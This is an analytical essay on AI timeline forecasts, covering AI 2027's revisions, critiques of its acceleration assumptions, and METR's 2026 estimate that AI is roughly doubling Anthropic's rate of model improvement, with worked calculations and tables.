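If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of its starting value. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach a working year (2,000 hours), assuming AI does not help with research.

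| Starting time horizon | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 58 months | 34 months |
| 15 seconds | 85 months | 39 months |
| 0.015 seconds | 130 months | 43 months |

Lowering the starting ability by a factor of 60,000 delays the accelerating forecast by only nine months. The date therefore depends little on the measurements and heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. At 5%, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and at 15%, after 30 months. titotal also argued that the accelerating curve fitted METR's earlier results poorly.

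AI 2027 argues for acceleration on the grounds that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. This is a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but forecasters cannot use it to determine when the acceleration will begin or how sharp it will be.

The forecasters replied that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility, called their forecast the best available and challenged critics to do better. At first they said the criticism would not move their median much, but one of them later said it might. They also acknowledged an error in a graph they had shared, whose curve rose faster than their model's central forecast.

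In December 2025, AI Futures Project released a new model. With median settings, it forecast that the superhuman coder would arrive in December 2031, five years later than the accelerating version of the old model had forecast.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments counted as a separate input | 1 year |
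| New estimates for time horizons and other values | 1 year |

The first row includes two mistakes in the old model. It had a bug in how it filled in AI's contribution between the present and the superhuman coder, and it ignored diminishing returns to research. The project attributes its change of view more to these improvements to the model than to anything AI systems had done since April.

### The AI Futures Model

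The new model is a feedback loop. Human and AI coders use computing power to run experiments, and research judgment (which the project calls "research taste") determines how much the team learns from each. The results raise software efficiency, which together with training compute gives effective compute. More effective compute makes AI better at both coding and research judgment.

Two brakes stop it from running away immediately. Extra coders help less and less if they have to wait for the same computers, and ideas become harder to find. A simple equation shows the effect of the second brake:

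growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β.

Suppose β is 1 and research effort grows by a steady percentage each year. Software efficiency eventually grows by the same percentage. If AI then permanently doubles research effort, software improves twice as fast at first, but each further improvement takes more effort, so growth falls back to the old rate. Software ends up twice as efficient as it would have been without AI's help. Progress stays at double speed only if AI's contribution keeps increasing, whereas the old model assumed that a single doubling of effort would be enough.

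The project divides the future into three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The project estimated when this would happen by extending METR's time-horizon trend and guessing the horizon required, but it expressed that requirement in effective compute, so a slowdown in chip production delays the estimated date. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's judgment and makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or runs into limits.

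The speed of the third stage depends mainly on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last. In *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so all later doublings together would take about 2.3 times as long as the first. In the new model's median case, with better judgment as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, and progress depends on more compute. But doubling times shrank in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shrank at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*.

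### Grading the predictions for 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's writers, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. On their preferred average, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, more data had raised the figure to about 75%.

Dividing the scenario's time to an event by the pace gives the actual time to that event. At a pace of 0.65, an event that the scenario places 21 months after publication arrives after 21/0.65, or about 32 months.

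| Pace | Rapid automation begins (month 21) | Superintelligence (month 33) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |

This assumes the pace stays the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff. After adjusting for that with their new model, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030 for the same sequence.

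The average combines very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late, while its annualized revenue of some $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the old model's central forecast, but at 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous curve in the published graph. The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories, whereas counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

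The most important number was AI's contribution to software research, since the scenario's 2027 events depend on AI speeding up research. The blog Second Thoughts points out that this contribution had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that date, and that the 65% average mostly reflected benchmarks, data centers and other things only indirectly related to what AI can do in practice. If the contribution had stayed at 17% of the predicted pace, month 21 of the story would have arrived in 2035. A reply to the blog objected that company revenue, another measure of practical usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. The 17% figure was also low largely because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped researchers in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about what they had originally assumed for the beginning.

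### Revisions in both directions

In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his earlier by a similar amount. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give four reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They switched to METR's larger task suite, added newly tested models and shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At a steady four months per doubling, that last change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

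Kokotajlo had partly expected this in December, when he mentioned private information that suggested earlier dates and predicted that the next revision would go in that direction. A sound forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, so the published median of late 2029 was probably later than his evidence justified.

The August revision changed the dates only slightly but replaced the weakest part of the model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreement about the curve can lead to vastly different dates. titotal had criticized much the same weaknesses. They now favor coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles and extend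 that trend. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means no help, so a programmer who goes from 1.5 times to twice the normal speed has doubled the gain from AI.

At that point Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole team thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic.

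### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

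The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased Anthropic models. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the index's growth rates as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 afterwards. METR estimates the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall estimate of a doubling, with a range from 1.3 to 3, also draws on other evidence.

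METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of it, while other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. One researcher METR interviewed said that it used to take a day or two just to code an idea and get the experiment running, and that with AI's help it was worth trying more ideas. Others had AI monitor experiments or take measurements that would once have been too much trouble.

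From these estimates, AI Futures Project inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically been. A simple calculation gives the same result:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

Both inputs are uncertain. METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

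| Total acceleration | Due to AI, if its share is 80% | Due to AI, if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 1.95 |

To speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, researchers have to work much more than 1.7 times as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using a factor of two. Progress in effective compute comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. If each contributes half and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Software research needs labor and computers for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling the rate of progress requires nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra initially estimates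 a requirement of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12, close to this estimate. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra's figure depends on the assumed square root.

When AI Futures Project used its model to reproduce the approximate course of *AI 2027*, AI's contribution reached 1.7 in April 2027, five months later than METR's estimate implies. In the February grading, AI's contribution to research had been further behind schedule than any other quantity. It may have grown extremely fast between the two comparisons, but they also use different evidence. Some of the reversal may come from replacing the team's own estimate of how much AI helps researchers with one inferred from benchmark scores.

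### Keeping only the runs that match

The new estimate was unlikely under the model. In August, even the model's most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) kept the model and its ranges of values but discarded every simulated run that did not match the estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

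They then added a second condition, that AI's contribution in May 2026 had been a factor of 1.2, which moved the forecast later. Seven invented runs show how that can happen.

| Run | Factor in May 2026 | Factor in November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05 | 1.7 | January 2027 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.7 | February 2027 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.7 | September 2027 |
| D | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2029 |
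| E | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2030 |
| F | 1.05 | 1.1 | 2032 |
| G | 1.0 | 1.05 | 2035 |

The median date for the milestone across all seven runs is 2029. Requiring 1.7 in November leaves runs A, B and C, with a median of February 2027. Most of those runs reach 1.7 by rising quickly from almost nothing, and at that rate they soon go much further. Also requiring 1.2 in May leaves only C. In that run, AI's contribution has grown more slowly and takes longer to reach the milestone.

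Filtering applies Bayes' rule correctly if the evidence is certain, but METR's estimate is uncertain. Suppose, to simplify, that 4% of runs have a factor of 1.7 and the other 96% have 1.2, and that METR's findings are five times as likely if the true factor is 1.7 as if it is 1.2. The chance that the factor is 1.7 then rises from 4% to 17%. The findings would have to be 24 times as likely to raise that chance to 50%, yet discarding the other runs sets it to 100%. A better calculation would keep every run and weight it by how well it fits the evidence.

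A second danger is that the model itself may be wrong, since it assigned the actual outcome a probability below 4%. The surviving runs have unusual combinations of parameter values, and they may match November's figure for reasons unrelated to what happened at Anthropic. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research judgment of a typical human researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that models could not design useful evaluations. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the model's error but reached no strong conclusion.

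They also used simpler methods, most of which gave later dates.

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs with a factor of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Extend recent growth in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend AI's contribution per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the level of automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
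| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on data from one company. If Anthropic's index exaggerates the company's recent progress, several of the dates are too early. Only the first method allows for further acceleration as AI automates more of the work, so the dates from the others could also be too late.

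### How strong the evidence is

Outsiders can check only part of the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. According to 凤凰网, AI Futures Project distinguishes the factor of 1.9, which a published curve supports, from the 80% share and the factor of 1.7, which have much less public evidence behind them.

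METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's independence makes a biased summary less likely, but does not protect against errors in the data, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

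A company's own index can include unreleased models, and so show progress months before the public sees it. Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, and that the internal models rule out that interpretation. But the company chooses the tests and decides which results to publish. Like Epoch AI's index, the AECI depends on estimates of how hard each benchmark is, and different assumptions about difficulty produce the range from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of its tests have clear goals and answers that a program can check, so the index may overstate progress on tasks that require judgment.

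Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, so comparing them would hide some of Anthropic's real progress.

Epoch AI's public index provides a rough outside check on METR's figure. If the frontier had grown by 29 points a year since October 2025 instead of about 15, it would have been some 15 points above the old trend by November 2026. It was six or seven points above, which implies that it grew about 1.4 times as fast as before. This comparison mixes developers, leaves out unreleased models and spans a change in the index's statistical model, so it cannot refute METR's figure, but it suggests that the doubling had not yet fully reached the public frontier.

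Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, and that its internal index had risen at a steady rate. Anthropic may have found better ways to use AI in research, or may have more capable internal models. The two companies' indices may also respond differently to the same progress, but outsiders can't test this while both are private. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. A forecaster who applies Anthropic's rate to the whole industry assumes that the other leading companies will soon show the same acceleration, and there is still little published evidence for that.
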